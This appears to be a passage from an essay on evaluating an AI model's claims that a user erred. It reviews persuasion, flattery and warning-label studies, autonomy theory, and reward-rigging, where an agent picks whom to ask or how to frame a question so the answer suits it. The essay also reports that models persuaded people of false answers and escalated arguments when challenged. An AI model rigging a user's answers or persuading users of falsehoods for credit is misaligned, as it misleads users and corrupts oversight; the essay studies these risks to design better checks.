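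The second experiment was the same except that the 128 students never saw the correct answers. They switched 90% of the time for a helpful adviser, 88% for a mixed one and 89% for an unhelpful one, so the adviser's record made no difference.

Perhaps people will believe anyone about a question they were guessing at. So in the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers used as the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Every adviser now argued for a wrong answer, whatever its record. The researchers randomly assigned whether students saw the correct answers along the way, and whether they had a conversation with the adviser or just read a one-line hint stating its answer. The table gives the share of students who abandoned their correct answer.

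| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Both advisers were giving bad advice at that point and only their records differed, so the 48% and the 38% don't show that people prefer bad advice. The gap between the two figures is also small enough to be chance. But both figures are worryingly high. Without feedback, more than four in ten students let a model talk them out of a correct answer they were nearly certain of, and a record of constant error did not protect them.

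Feedback helped a lot against the bad adviser, but it seems to have made students more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong. Students who had seen the good adviser get four questions right gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had the same adviser but no feedback. An assistant's good record on the odds of burst pipes might similarly lead Ruth to trust it too much when it comments on her motives.

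Ruth can eventually check what the assistant says about pipes, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could show her whether fear made her choose the low deductible. In that respect, she is like the students who never saw the answers. She might follow the assistant even if she suspects it is unreliable. Students in the second experiment said that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, and then followed all three equally. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its answer.

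### Human advisers and flattery

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the models with other participants and gave them the same instructions. Everyone these participants advised saw the correct answers afterwards. Over all the questions, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, 83% sided with the model and 50% with the human. Participants trusted the model from the start, but less after it made mistakes.

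A good record also increased switching more when the adviser was a model. On the final question, participants switched 90% of the time for a helpful model and 55% for a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. But the human advisers were not experts and often knew no more physics than the people they advised. One explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". An expert adviser, such as an insurance broker, would presumably do better. Even so, expertise may not close the gap. Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues in which models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert debaters did.

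The researchers also used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the model had disagreed with the participant, the odds that the participant came to agree with it were about one and a half times as high if it used flattery, and about two and a half times as high if it did so in its opening message. The second figure is better evidence of an effect, because flattery late in a conversation might be the model's response to someone who has already given in. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused the agreement. Flattery clearly isn't essential, because GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

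Knowing the subject did not measurably protect people from being persuaded, but only 3% of the self-ratings of expertise were "advanced", so experts were barely tested. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### How much the truth helps

People's agreement is evidence for a claim only if they agree more readily when it is true. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. The model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The gap may be larger for humans partly because people find it hard to argue well for something they think is false. The human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves, while the models defended false answers fluently.

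Jones and colleagues pooled the questions from all four experiments on which the adviser's record could not distort the result. Models persuaded participants of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time. Almost all of this difference came from confident participants. Among people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one percentage point. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points, because 77% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer and 60% of those who were right switched to the wrong one. Even in this group, people agreed with a true claim only about 1.3 times as often as with a false one, a ratio known as the likelihood ratio.

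Even this much seems to require conversation. In the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones on the first four questions when they could discuss them. With one-line hints, they accepted true answers no more often than false ones (25% against 32%). So talking to the assistant would make Ruth more likely to accept a false allegation, as the false-memory experiments also suggested, but it may be her only chance of noticing what is wrong with it.

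That chance depends on how much she already knows, and she probably knows least when the allegation is about her motives. If the results carry over from physics to motives, a true allegation about motives has the smallest advantage over a false one. They may not carry over fully, because people probably care more about their own motives than about billiard balls. The participants also had no money at stake, and the researchers measured their beliefs right after the conversation, so some may have changed their minds back the next day.

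### A medical study with a better result

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each answered about six questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an analysis of each question by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases.

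That last figure is a share of all cases, including those where the participant did not start with a right answer. As a share of the cases where they did, it is roughly 6%. It also varied by model, from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model.

The rise in accuracy doesn't show that participants could tell a good analysis from a bad one. The models were right in 65% of cases, so someone who copied them every time would have beaten the participants' 57.5%. Many participants do seem to have been copying. When Cheng and colleagues coded the explanations that people wrote for their changes, 58.9% of the coded cases fitted authority bias, in which a person accepts an answer because it comes from an apparently expert source. (In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models that cited authorities were less persuasive. People may treat the model itself as the authority, and not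 need it to cite any.)

The pattern of who changed their answers is better evidence of judgment. Participants who started out wrong and read an analysis with the right answer switched to it 36.4% of the time, while those who started out right and read an analysis with a wrong answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time. So they followed good advice more than three times as often as bad advice. Confidence probably explains part of this difference, since people who know an answer tend to be surer of it.

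A factor of three is partial discrimination, and far more than the students managed. Several differences between the studies could account for it:

- The medical participants knew something about the questions. Each question had more than one wrong answer, so 45.7% was better than guessing, while the students' 49% on two-way questions was not.
- The models in the medical study were trying to answer correctly. An honest but mistaken analysis can still contain facts that point to the right answer, and in 32 cases people read a wrong analysis and then moved to the right answer. The models that had to defend false answers to the students made false statements in 94% of those conversations.
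- The medical participants read a fixed text. Nothing answered their objections.
- They saw the correct answers after making their changes, which may have made them more careful on later questions.

Ruth's assistant is presumably honest, like the models in the medical study. In other respects she is more like the students, because she is having a conversation, will never be shown the correct answers, and knows the disputed facts only vaguely. I don't expect her to do as well as people answering questions in their own profession.

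### Arguing back and asking for reasons

If Ruth tests the allegation by challenging it, the model may defend it more strongly, even if it is wrong. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study that logged all 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the model produced more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used an even wider range of appeals. The model escalated in this way even when its answer was wrong.

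The study documents what the model did, but not how often the consultants gave in. GPT-4 is also old by now, though newer models may not yield more easily. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models abandoned a false answer in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend one, and more often when the participant disagreed at the start. Most of those cases involved GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions on which models gave way most. These models were instructed to persuade, so an ordinary assistant may back down sooner, particularly if it is sycophantic. Either way, an assistant's reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether the person made the mistake. If Ruth objects three times and then agrees, she may have seen that the assistant was right, or she may have run out of objections.

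She could also check whether the assistant gives good reasons. Landes and colleagues tested how much reasons matter, using everyday moral dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. In their first study, with 189 people, advice written by a model had the same influence whether participants believed it came from ChatGPT or a philosopher, although they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

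In the second study, 490 people tried an "AdviceAI" that was either useful or absurd. The absurd version told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated it far lower, but when it later gave them ordinary advice about a dilemma, they moved towards that advice as much as people who had used the useful version.

The third study gave 663 people a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some received it with a proper argument, some with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some with nonsense, such as a warning that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. The proper argument persuaded people no more than the restatement did. The nonsense moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

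The arguments in that third study may not have fairly tested whether good reasons persuade people. Participants in the first study rated the selfish advice 39 out of 100 for quality on average, and the altruistic advice 79. The argument may also have told people little they hadn't already considered, since anyone can see that $300 is more than $200. The assistant's calculation about Ruth's premiums, by contrast, might be new to her. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who agrees after a good explanation agrees because of it.

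### Whether warnings help

An obvious remedy is to warn people. Researchers have tried several warnings, which differ in their content and in the kind of influence they are meant to stop.

The simplest warning is a label saying that a message comes from an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

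*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and three labels of increasing severity. The first disclosed only that the user was talking to an AI, the second disclosed that the AI was sycophantic, and the third added that sycophancy can affect relationships and well-being.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people about persuasion instead. Before discussing politics with a model, participants read that models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The two experiments had 3,208 participants in total.

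In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more demanding approach. Some participants acted as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating sample answers and picking the response that would earn a higher reward. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a persuasive chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

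| Intervention | What it changed | What it did not change |
|---|---|---|
| AI label (Gallegos and colleagues) | Who people thought had written the message | Attitude change, judged accuracy, willingness to share |
| Sycophancy warnings (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) | Perceptions of the AI; dependence on it | Susceptibility to its influence |
| Persuasion warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Attitude change, which fell by 48% | General trust in AI |
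| Role-play training (Fan and colleagues) | AI literacy; odds of paying or picking the featured hotel, which fell by 42% | Trust in AI, which fell about equally in both groups |

Chance doesn't easily explain why the persuasion warning worked and the AI label didn't. The messages in the labelling study moved people by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the study was large enough to detect a 3-point difference between labels, so Gallegos and colleagues would very probably have noticed if labels had halved persuasion. The role-play result is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance.

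A likelier explanation is that a persuasion warning tells people about a motive, while a label tells them only the source. Knowing that a message comes from an AI gives people no particular reason to doubt it, and they may even expect it to be well informed. If they know that it may be one-sided, they have a reason to wonder what it left out. Orchinik and Rand designed their warning around this idea, and they found that also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

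This doesn't explain why the sycophancy warnings failed, since they also disclosed something suspicious. The direction of the influence may matter. In the political experiments, the model nearly always argued against the participant's view, so a suspicious participant could simply keep her opinion. A sycophantic model agrees with the user, so someone who learns that it flatters people can think less of it and still believe she was right in the argument with her sister, because she already believed that. The Decoder reports similar failures in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, where neither a more neutral tone nor knowing that a reply came from an AI protected people's judgments of their own conduct.

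If this is right, whether a warning would help Ruth depends on how the conversation began. If she was happy with her plan and the assistant brought up the mistake, a warning that the assistant may be giving only one side might help her hold on to her view. The warning would probably help much less if she already regretted the plan and the assistant agreed. No one seems to have tested either case, and Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning may work differently outside politics.

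The studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. People's opinions of an AI often don't match how much they rely on it. This was true of the students who rated an adviser unreliable but followed it, and of the people who had used the absurd AdviceAI. So a warning can make people think worse of a model without changing what they accept from it, or halve its influence without changing their trust in AI. Finding out whether a warning protects Ruth therefore requires looking at what she agrees to rather than how she rates the assistant.

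A warning can reduce agreement without making the remaining agreement more informative. Suppose people accept 80% of true allegations and 60% of false ones, and a warning halves these figures to 40% and 30%. Fewer people accept a false allegation, but more people reject a true one, and agreement is still equally weak evidence that an allegation is true. To make agreement stronger evidence, a warning would have to reduce agreement with false allegations by a larger proportion than agreement with true ones.

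The role-play study comes closest to testing this, because it included both a real charity and a chatbot that tried to get money for no cause. The training lowered the share of people who paid in both cases. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones (an average of $71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). That is the pattern one would hope for, but the study spread 274 people over six groups, so these averages come from very few payers.

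## What the agreement must show, and how much it is worth as evidence

Ruth's agreement can depend on whether the allegation is true only if the allegation is definite enough to be true or false, and "That was a mistake" is too vague. The assistant told her that she wanted to keep her costs down but chose the low deductible because a high one scared her. She might agree that this was a mistake because she had the odds wrong, or because she now thinks fear is a bad reason to buy insurance, and the assistant would record the same yes in both cases.

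### Four meanings of "mistake"

| What the assistant alleges | What it could mean for Ruth | What could settle it apart from her agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A misread fact | She thought a large claim was as likely as not | The real odds, and evidence of what she believed when she chose |
| A slip | She decided on the high deductible and ticked the wrong box | Evidence of what she had decided, and the form she sent |
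| A breach of her own rule | She never insures against losses she can pay from savings, but did so here | The rule as she held it beforehand, with its exceptions, and her savings at the time |
| A wrong aim | She wanted to avoid a sudden bill and should have wanted the lowest average cost | Nothing outside her own judgment |

Each of these mistakes except a wrong aim has a standard that the assistant doesn't control, with one part about the world and one about Ruth. For example, anyone can look up the odds of a large claim, but Ruth misread them only if she believed they were different.

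The rule needs the most care. If the assistant infers it from Ruth's past purchases, it is the assistant's theory about her, not a rule she holds. She may also have broken a rule she does hold on purpose, as most people did in the axiom violations that Herweg and colleagues could interpret.

The assistant should have to say which of the four it means before Ruth answers. Otherwise it can change the allegation when she rebuts it. For example, if she proves she knew the odds, it can say the mistake was really about fear.

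### Whether she understood her options

In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, the economists Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. The best choice is the option x, from the set of available options X, that maximises u(F), where F gives the probabilities of the consequences of choosing x and u measures how much the person values them. A characterization failure is being wrong about X or F, for example by misreading a fact. A judgment failure is applying some other standard, v, in place of u, as when someone pursues the wrong aim. An optimization failure, such as a slip, is getting all of this right and still not finding or picking the best option. A broken rule could be a symptom of any of these failures.

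They call a choice "improvable" rather than a "mistake" if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect reasoning would choose differently. An improvable choice may not be a mistake. Perhaps Ruth took the first plan that looked acceptable because comparing all of them would have taken her an evening. An assistant that can compare plans in seconds may find her a better one, but she wasn't wrong to want to keep her evening free.

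The leading test for improvable choices checks whether people understood their options. To find out how well it works, Bernheim and colleagues had 999 people choose between pairs of bags of coloured tickets. In some tasks every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, such as $16 in one bag and 0.5 × $30 in the other, so luck played no part and one bag was always worth more. Before each choice, about two-thirds of the participants filled in a table with each colour's odds and payout.

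People picked the better bag 97% of the time after a correct table and 65% of the time after an incorrect one. Misunderstanding was therefore a good warning sign, but in about a quarter of the wrong choices, people had described both bags correctly and still took the one that paid less. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some of them didn't trust their own arithmetic, since they tended to avoid the bag that required a calculation.

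We could test Ruth in a similar way by asking her what she'd pay on a claim under each plan and how likely she thought a large claim was. An error would be evidence that she misread a fact, and that evidence wouldn't depend on her agreeing with anyone.

In other tasks the bags held real gambles, such as $16 for certain against an even chance of $30. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have taken the certain money in half of these tasks. People took it 74% of the time, and more often after describing the options correctly (75%) than incorrectly (67%). Misunderstanding the odds or the payments therefore doesn't seem to explain their caution. This is some evidence for the cautious Ruth, though not strong evidence, because a test that missed a quarter of the errors in easy tasks probably misses more when people face real gambles.

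An assistant could also look for other signs of a mistake, such as doubt, but people often doubt a choice because its outcome is uncertain. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they weren't completely confident in their choices between gambles. Only 22% of the choices had a top-rated reason that implied the person might have decided badly. For half of the choices, a top-rated reason was simply that the option they picked was risky. If Ruth says she isn't sure about her plan, she may only mean that she doesn't know whether a pipe will burst.

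The assistant also can't safely argue that a choice is a mistake because it resembles an error people make elsewhere. People in the experiment also favoured the safer-looking bag when neither bag involved luck, where this could only be an error. This doesn't establish that caution about real gambles is an error too, because much of the resemblance came from people who mistook the fixed payments for gambles. Among choices that people understood, the bias shrank sharply in the tasks without luck, while the caution about real gambles remained.

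### When the alleged mistake is in what she wanted

None of these tests applies if Ruth knew the odds, ticked the box she meant to tick and wanted to avoid a big bill. Bernheim and colleagues can define a judgment failure mathematically, but they doubt that evidence could ever prove one. They discuss the claim that people consume too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to health. A researcher might show that people never consider the health risks, underestimate them, or don't realise what the resulting illness would do to their lives. These are all failures to understand the consequences. If someone understands all the consequences and still prefers the drink, the researcher has no further fact to show them.

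The same reasoning can improve the assistant's allegation. "You gave too much weight to fear" may imply a claim that someone can check, for instance that Ruth expected a $1,000 bill to make her miss a mortgage payment when her savings would have covered it. In that case the assistant should allege that factual mistake instead.

If no such claim is left, the allegation is only about what Ruth wants, and she might come to agree with it in two ways. She may have cared about average cost all along and needed the explanation to notice. Or she may have wanted to avoid big bills until the conversation changed her mind. Either way she says yes and buys the high-deductible plan next year, and she may sincerely remember having always wanted it. But her original choice was a mistake by her standards at the time only if she already cared about average cost.

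Ruth's new preference may suit her better, but it doesn't support the assistant's claim about her old one. A check that counts a changed preference as a confirmed mistake rewards the assistant for changing people instead of understanding them. Evidence from before the conversation might show whether Ruth discovered a mistake or changed her preference. If she has complained for years about paying too much for insurance, she more likely discovered a mistake.

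### Agreement that is her own

Some philosophers would give Ruth's agreement a larger role on questions about her aims. Fear moved her to buy the plan, but she can ask whether she wants fear to move her. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) says that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her. If Ruth reflects and rejects fear as a motive, then on this view her choice to buy the plan was not fully hers.

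Identifying with a motive can mean admitting that one has it or approving of it. Someone who says "Yes, I was scared" may still think fear was an excellent reason to spend $300. Dworkin dropped identification as an explicit requirement partly because of objections like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. His later view requires, among other things, that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire. For the assistant's allegation to be right, Ruth has to wish that fear had not decided the matter, rather than just recognise that she felt it.

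Dworkin also set conditions on the reflection, which he called procedural independence. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his requirement that nobody influence a person so as to make her identification "in some way alien to the individual". This concerns only how she reached her view, so she could think it over freely, decide to leave every money decision to her sister, and still be procedurally independent.

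Other philosophers also require substantive independence, meaning that other people must not constrain her when she forms her desires and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) raises the worry that this would reserve autonomy for ways of life that are acceptable under a particular theory. Vice thinks content has to matter anyway. Using characters from novels by Kazuo Ishiguro and Henry James, she argues that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly not be autonomous.

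The procedural version seems safer for a check on an AI system, though she may be right about whole lives, which are her subject. A designer who marked Ruth's preferences as acceptable or unacceptable would substitute his own standards for hers, which is what the check is meant to detect in an assistant.

Procedural independence must allow some influence, or nobody could tell Ruth the odds. It requires that the influence inform her rather than contaminate her answer. An explanation informs her about the allegation if it includes something that would be different if the allegation were false. Suppose the assistant says that she overestimated the risk. A table of claims for houses like hers informs her, because its numbers would be different if large claims were common. A friendly remark that most people feel silly about these purchases afterwards doesn't inform her, because the assistant could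 make it whether or not she had made a mistake.

A true statement can fail this test. Ruth pays $300 a year for protection worth $100 on average, and pointing this out is useful if she hasn't done the sum. But the statement would be just as true if she were cautious and had chosen well, so it doesn't show whether her choice was a mistake. If she says yes because the figures sound bad, the assistant has made her answer less reliable as evidence of her aims.

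### Everyone is influenced by someone

If Ruth's parents brought her up to dread debt, that upbringing also affects what she thinks of the dread when she reflects on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that a manipulated person's reflective judgments may be as tainted as the choices she reflects on. To test those judgments, she would need to reflect again at a higher level, then test that reflection in the same way, and so on without end.

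The usual reply puts conditions on how a person reflects, such as freedom from distorting factors or the right kind of causal history. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, accepts that "no person is self-made" and looks at how someone came to have her preferences. He rejects checking only whether they fit together, because a manipulator could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires. The same problem arises if the assistant persuades Ruth that fear explains her insurance, her savings account and her choice of car, since the explanation may be very neat even though the assistant supplied all of it.

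Christman also discusses the philosopher Robert Young's test of whether a person still identifies with a desire once she knows how she acquired it. Someone could tell Ruth that the assistant picked the description that made her look foolish, when it could have presented the $300 as $25 a month. If she then takes back her agreement, the description was probably responsible for it. If she doesn't, the result is harder to interpret because, as Christman points out, sufficiently fierce conditioning could survive the disclosure.

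He also argues that someone can autonomously choose a strange way of forming her preferences. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to argue as hard as it can against her plan, because she thinks best under pressure. If she then agrees that the plan was a mistake, her agreement may be fully autonomous, but it is poor evidence that she made one, because the assistant could have argued just as hard against the right plan.

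The regress is therefore a smaller problem for a check than for a theory of autonomy. A check has to test whether the assistant would have got Ruth to agree even if the allegation had been false. It doesn't require her to be free of all influence. Her upbringing came before the assistant spoke, and it helped form the standards that the allegation is about.

### Rigging the answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) treat a similar problem mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an artificial agent that learns what to aim for while acting on what it has learned so far. An assistant is in this position if it asks Ruth what she wants and then gets credit for satisfying her answer.

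In their framework, a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given a history h of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct R depends only on μ, the environment the agent is in, so that the history matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h) = the sum, over all environments μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that is only learning a fixed fact can't expect its investigation to push the answer in a particular direction.

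In their main example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. It can ask either its mother or its father, and it adopts whatever aim that parent names. Whether the child can influence the result depends on what the parents would answer.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
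| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal chances | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child can treat the right career as a fact and discover it by asking either of them. If they answer independently, asking one parent instead of the other doesn't change the odds. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child accepts whichever answer it gets as final, so the right career is banker if it asks the mother and doctor if it asks the father. No fixed fact about the environment can produce both results, so the child partly decides the answer by choosing whom to ask.

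When the child knows in advance that its parents disagree, it can choose its aim by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a banker's aim is easier to satisfy and yields 10 points, against 1 for a doctor's. An agent that maximises points will therefore ask the mother, who would say banker, even if asking her loses it a point under either aim, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. In a simulated version where both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking either of them, so its aim formally stayed undecided while it collected the banker's money.

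The two descriptions of Ruth's plan can take the place of the two parents. If she would say she wants low costs when the plan is described as "$300 for protection worth $100", but protection when it is described as "$25 a month", then the assistant decides what she wants by choosing how to ask. If the assistant can demonstrate success more easily by cutting her bills, it has a reason to use the first description. Training that rewards the result could be enough to cause this, even if the assistant has no intention to deceive her.

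Checking that both descriptions get the same overall rate of agreement isn't enough to rule this out, because it only tests for something like unriggability. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin decides which colour it plays, and normally it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easy. Similarly, two descriptions could each persuade 40 out of 100 people that they made a mistake, but persuade a different 40.

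Their remedy uses a counterfactual. An agent whose goal is whatever someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if its goal is what someone *would have* written had nobody switched it on. For Ruth, the equivalent is what she would have said without the assistant's explanation.

The assistant couldn't influence that answer, but the answer would also leave out anything useful the assistant could have told her. The mathematics allows other baselines, such as what she would have said after a fixed explanation from someone else, but it doesn't determine which one is right. In the simulations, Armstrong and colleagues specified that the mother's answer was correct, and whoever designs a check for Ruth has to make a similar choice.

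### What a yes is worth

These definitions are all-or-nothing, and a conversation with a person will hardly ever be completely uninfluenceable. For a real check, the useful question is how much a yes should change anyone's opinion of the allegation. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule for updating them is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

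The prior odds are the odds before Ruth answers, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio for a yes is the share of people who agree when the allegation is true, divided by the share who agree when it is false.

Suppose an assistant makes the same kind of allegation about each of 100 people and is right about 40 of them. The prior probability that an allegation is right is 40%, so the prior odds are 40/60, or 2/3. The assistant could use a persuasive explanation or a neutral one.

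| | Persuasive explanation | Neutral explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, of the 40 who made the mistake | 32 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| Agree, of the 60 who did not | 36 (60%) | 6 (10%) |
| Agree in total | 68 | 34 |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 80/60 = 4/3 | 70/10 = 7 |
| Posterior odds after a yes | 2/3 × 4/3 = 8/9 | 2/3 × 7 = 14/3 |
| Probability that the allegation is true after a yes | 47% | 82% |

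The persuasive explanation gets twice as much agreement, but that agreement is much weaker evidence of a mistake. Even when a user agrees, the allegation is still more likely to be false than true. Yet a company could accurately report that 68% of its users confirmed the assistant's judgment, which sounds much better than the 34% it could report otherwise.

Switching to the neutral explanation loses four correct agreements but prevents 30 false ones. That seems worthwhile. Bernheim and colleagues argue that false positives are the worse error in this kind of testing, because another test may catch an improvable choice that the first one missed. They add that anyone who wants to overrule a free choice should meet a high standard of proof.

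High agreement can guarantee that the evidence is weak. If 40 people made the mistake and 68 agree that they did, at least 28 of the 68 are wrong, however good the explanation was. In general, once someone agrees, the probability that they made the mistake can't exceed the prior probability divided by the agreement rate. If the prior probability is 40% and 90% of people agree, the limit is 44%.

This limit depends on knowing the prior. If the assistant were right about 97 people in 100 instead of 40, the neutral explanation would also get about 68% agreement, and almost every yes would be correct. So the agreement rate alone can't distinguish an accurate assistant from a persuasive one. Telling them apart also requires an estimate of how often people agree when the allegation is false.

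Measured likelihood ratios vary a lot. The persuasion rates that Jones and colleagues found for models, 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones, would raise a prior of 40% only to about 43%. The comprehension tables in the ticket experiment were stronger evidence. People had filled in the table incorrectly before about 75% of their wrong choices and 17% of their right ones, a ratio of roughly 4.5. Because only 11% of choices were wrong, an incorrect table raised the probability of a wrong choice to just 35%. These figures come from simple tasks with a known right answer, but they suggest that Ruth's answers to a few questions about what she understood could be stronger evidence than her agreement with a persuasive explanation.

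The ratio will probably also differ between kinds of mistake. Suppose people agree with 90% of true allegations about slips and 5% of false ones, but with 80% of true allegations about their own rules and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 18 for slips and about 1.3 for rules. A designer who pooled equal numbers of each kind would get about 2.6, which is much too low for slips and about twice as high as it should be for rules. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate the ratio for a wrong aim, because they would need to know which allegations are true without relying on the person's agreement.

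## Recording what the person wants before the system speaks

To tell whether Ruth misread a fact, broke a rule of her own or changed her mind, a designer needs to know what she believed and wanted before the assistant commented on her plan. She can't reliably report this afterwards, because the conversation may have altered her memory. A *baseline* is a record she makes of her beliefs and wants before the assistant speaks.

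### What goes into a baseline

A baseline needs to record Ruth's choice, the facts she believes, her reasons, her confidence, and the rules she wants her choices to follow. Here is one she might fill in on the day she buys the plan.

| Item | What Ruth writes | What it is for later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The $500 deductible, at $1,500 a year; this is the one she meant to pick | Detecting a slip, or a false report of what she chose |
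| Facts | A one-in-eight chance of a large claim each year; $900 in savings | Detecting a misread fact |
| Reasons | "I couldn't find $1,500 at short notice" | Comparing with the reasons she gives after an explanation |
| Confidence | 70% sure that she would pick the same plan next week | Finding out whether she had a settled view |
| Rules | She doesn't insure against losses she can pay from savings | Detecting a breach of her own rule |

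Suppose the assistant says she misjudged the odds. Her estimate was a little high, but the error can't have mattered much, because she paid $300 for extra cover that was worth $125 a year on her estimate and $100 on the correct one. If the assistant says she broke her rule, the record contradicts it, because her savings would cover a $500 bill but not a $1,500 one. If she agrees anyway, the explanation probably caused her to agree.

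The baseline can't disprove the claim that fear decided the matter. Her written reason may also be wrong, but the assistant couldn't have influenced it. Her recorded confidence helps interpret any later agreement, since Jones and colleagues found that confident people were better at telling true claims from false ones.

The best time to record what a person wants is when she makes the choice. If the assistant is reviewing a plan she bought three years ago, a designer can still question her before the assistant says she made a mistake, but hindsight may already have changed what she remembers. The designer should therefore mark the entry as late.

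### A procedure for finding people's own rules

The rules are the hardest item to record, because people agree to many sensible-sounding principles that they don't live by. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), two economists, found a way to make the question serious in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They wanted to know whether people who violate the axioms of decision theory regard this as an error, as Savage did after his lunch with Allais. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three steps:

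1. Participants considered one rule at a time, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles that paid up to $30. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make it themselves, and they had to wait 30 seconds before answering.
2. They made 33 choices between actual gambles, which the researchers had picked to tempt them into violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and the gambles they had chosen. They could change the gambles, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

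At the end, the researchers drew one decision at random and paid each participant according to it. If they drew a rule the participant had picked, they used it to select a gamble for her and paid her the outcome. Someone who picked a rule just to sound rational therefore risked getting a gamble she didn't want. The equivalent for Ruth would be to ask whether she would let her savings rule determine next year's plan without her input.

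The first two columns below show the share of participants who picked each rule and the share who picked its opposite. The last three show what people did when they had violated a rule they picked. These three don't quite add up to 100% because people occasionally changed both, or changed the gambles and were still inconsistent.

| Rule | Picked it | Picked its opposite | Changed the gambles | Dropped the rule | Left both |
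|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of reaching any given amount | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
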